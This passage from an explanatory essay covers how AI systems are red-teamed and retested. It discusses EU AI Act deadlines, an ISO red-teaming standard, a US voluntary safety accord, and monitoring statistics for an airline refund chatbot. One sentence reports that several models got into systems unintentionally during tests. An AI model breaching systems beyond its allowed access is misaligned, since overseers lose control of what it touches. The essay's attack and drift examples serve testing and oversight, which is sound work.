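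Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a week before that date, an amendment postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in regulated products, it will apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation's two main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards were late and so were the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

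The amendment also affects retesting. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, and its maker would have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

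The airline's chatbot probably isn't high-risk. The amendment clarifies that software meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient isn't a safety component, and handling refunds isn't among the high-risk uses.

The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2, 2025, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the 2026 amendment didn't suspend or postpone them. They cover general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and report serious incidents without undue delay (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The article on fines for these developers took effect on August 2, 2026 (*Article 113, EU AI Act*).

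The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for testing, particularly before a model's first release, and allows developers to do it internally or use outside testers. Developers should then keep assessing the risks for as long as the model exists.

The airline still needs its own tests, because the developer of the language model tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons and has no reason to check whether a passenger with a 179-minute delay can get compensation.

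The newest duty took effect on December 2, 2026, with bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. Safeguards are adequate only if they demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The maker of an image generator probably couldn't demonstrate this without a red-team exercise, although the regulation doesn't prescribe one. For child sexual abuse images, where the testing itself could be a crime, the regulation allows for legitimate red-teaming if national law provides a defence.

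### An unfinished standard and a voluntary accord

International standards bodies are working on a document about red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7. According to the ISO/IEC project description, it will give guidance on planning and carrying out exercises, recording the findings and using red-teaming throughout a system's life. The project began on April 15, 2025. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Another part of the series, on systems that generate text, will build on the red-teaming document, and ISO reports that a working group has drafted that part. So far, the only published standard available to companies is the general overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2.

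Once finished, the red-teaming document will be voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it. Following it won't automatically prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because only European standards that the Commission has requested have that effect.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the accord's terms, along with protection against models getting into systems unintentionally, as several had during tests earlier that year.

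The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on December 3, 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

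None of these deadlines is tied to a specific test. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was more specific. In it, companies committed to internal and external red-teaming for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. But that commitment covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, and it did not include auditors. The effect of the 2026 accord will depend largely on what the companies ask their auditors to examine, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes only a general aim, "to monitor model safety".

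### What should trigger a new test

A test result describes one version of a system at one time. Under the 2011 bank guidance, reasons to check whether a model still worked included changes in products, customers or market conditions, and any use beyond the model's original purpose. A chatbot has more parts that can change. The table lists some changes at the airline, including those to the chatbot's prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation).

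| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer releases a new version | Everything, with a new red-team exercise |
| Prompt | A new line asks the chatbot to be more generous | Polite requests for refunds, both due and not due |
| Filter | The airline lowers the threshold | Detection and false alarm rates, with and without misspellings |
| Tool | The chatbot can now change the name on a ticket | Attacks on this tool alone and together with refunds |
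| User group | Flights to Brazil begin | Real complaints in Portuguese |
| Attack | Someone publishes a new trick | The trick and variants of it |
| Live data | Messages about strikes triple | A new random sample of messages |

The last row is an example of drift, a gradual or sudden change in what users send. Drift can make old test results misleading even if the airline has changed nothing. New attacks have the same effect, because a chatbot that withstood every known method in March may fail against one invented in April.

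If another company runs the model, the airline may not notice when it changes. The airline should ask that company to keep the version fixed, or at least to announce updates. It can also send the chatbot the same 100 messages every night and check for a sudden shift in the answers. The 2011 guidance applied to purchased models as well as those built in-house, and the same reasoning holds here because the airline bears the loss whoever built the model.

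Repeating the full exercise after every edited sentence would cost too much, but automated tests, including the regression tests kept from earlier repairs, can run after each change. Human testers should attack the chatbot again when it gets a new ability, a new group of users or a new model. If nothing has changed, they should still do so about once a year, because old tests rarely reveal new kinds of failure.

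Before switching to a new version, the airline can run it alongside the old one on 1,000 recent messages, without letting the new one make payments. Employees then need to read only the cases where the two versions decide differently. Banks did something similar under the 2011 guidance, which recommended comparing both the original and the adjusted model with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original.

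### How monitoring supplies new tests

Suppose the airline starts flying to Brazil. Its filter normally flags about 4.5% of messages, so it should flag about 45 of the first 1,000 in Portuguese. The standard deviation of this count is:

√(1,000 × 0.045 × 0.955) ≈ 6.6

If only chance were involved, the count would usually stay within two standard deviations, or between about 32 and 58, but the filter flags 90. Either Brazilian passengers send more harmful messages or the filter misjudges harmless ones, and the count can't show which.

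An employee who knows Portuguese reads all 90 flagged messages and finds that 78 are harmless. She also reads 300 of the 910 messages that passed, to check for harmful ones the filter missed. Two of the 300 are harmful, which suggests about six among all 910. The false alarm rate is therefore about 8%, compared with 3% in English.

The airline removes names and booking numbers from the 80 misjudged messages. It gives 50 to the developers for the repair and keeps the other 30, along with variants of them, to test the repair. After the repair, the developers also rerun the English tests. All 80 messages then become part of the regression tests, and the airline keeps counting flags in case the repair stops working.

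How often staff reject a model's output is another useful signal. Bank supervisors call such a rejection an override, and in 2011 they treated a high override rate as a sign that the model needed revision. Suppose the airline's employees reverse 12 of 400 refund decisions in March and 31 of 400 in April. A difference this large would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The employees should sort the 31 cases by cause and write a group of tests for each cause.

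Overrides and complaints almost never reveal errors that benefit the people who would report them. The 2011 guidance warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. This applies even more to passengers, since someone who gets a $400 refund they aren't owed has no reason to write in. The airline should therefore check a random sample of the refunds it has paid as well as the ones it refused, and add each undeserved refund it finds to the red team's cases.

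### Should the law require testing?

One argument for mandatory tests is that the people harmed by a failure usually can't check the system themselves. A job applicant doesn't know whether the hiring software gave her a low score because of a typing error. Another is that a company that spends three months on red-teaming may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a legal duty would require both to test. It could also help testers like the ones whose leaders ordered them to stop an attack, since a manager who overrules a legal requirement takes a personal risk.

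The main worry is that such rules reward paperwork, because a document is much easier to inspect than a test's quality. A developer could try a list of old attacks, record that they failed and claim to have done adversarial testing, although an adaptive attacker might break the model within hours. The EU's demand for state-of-the-art methods is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the regulator's staff know what those methods are. Outsiders can't help much, because the Act keeps the documents confidential.

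Complying with rules also takes money that could be spent on testing. The EU acknowledged in its 2026 amendment that compliance was more burdensome than expected. US bank supervisors now stress that a practice suited to one bank may be useless at another.

Voluntary promises avoid some of these drawbacks, but companies can more easily meet them while doing little. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the White House accord as "police yourselves". Each company hires its own auditor, who may want to be rehired next year, and there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

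There is too little experience to settle the argument yet. The EU's testing duty for general-purpose models is 16 months old, fines have been possible for four months, and the high-risk duties haven't started. The case for a legal duty seems strongest where a failure could hurt many people who never chose to use the system. The paperwork problem is serious, but regulators can reduce it by checking things that are hard to fake. They could ask which findings changed the product, plant a known weakness to see whether the company's testers find it, or run new attacks themselves.

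A compulsory red-team exercise would be hard to justify for a refund chatbot. The airline already pays for undeserved refunds, and the Air Canada ruling shows that it can be liable for the chatbot's wrong answers, so it has a reason to test. That reason is weaker when passengers bear the loss, because few people will go to a tribunal over a $200 refund that the chatbot wrongly refused.
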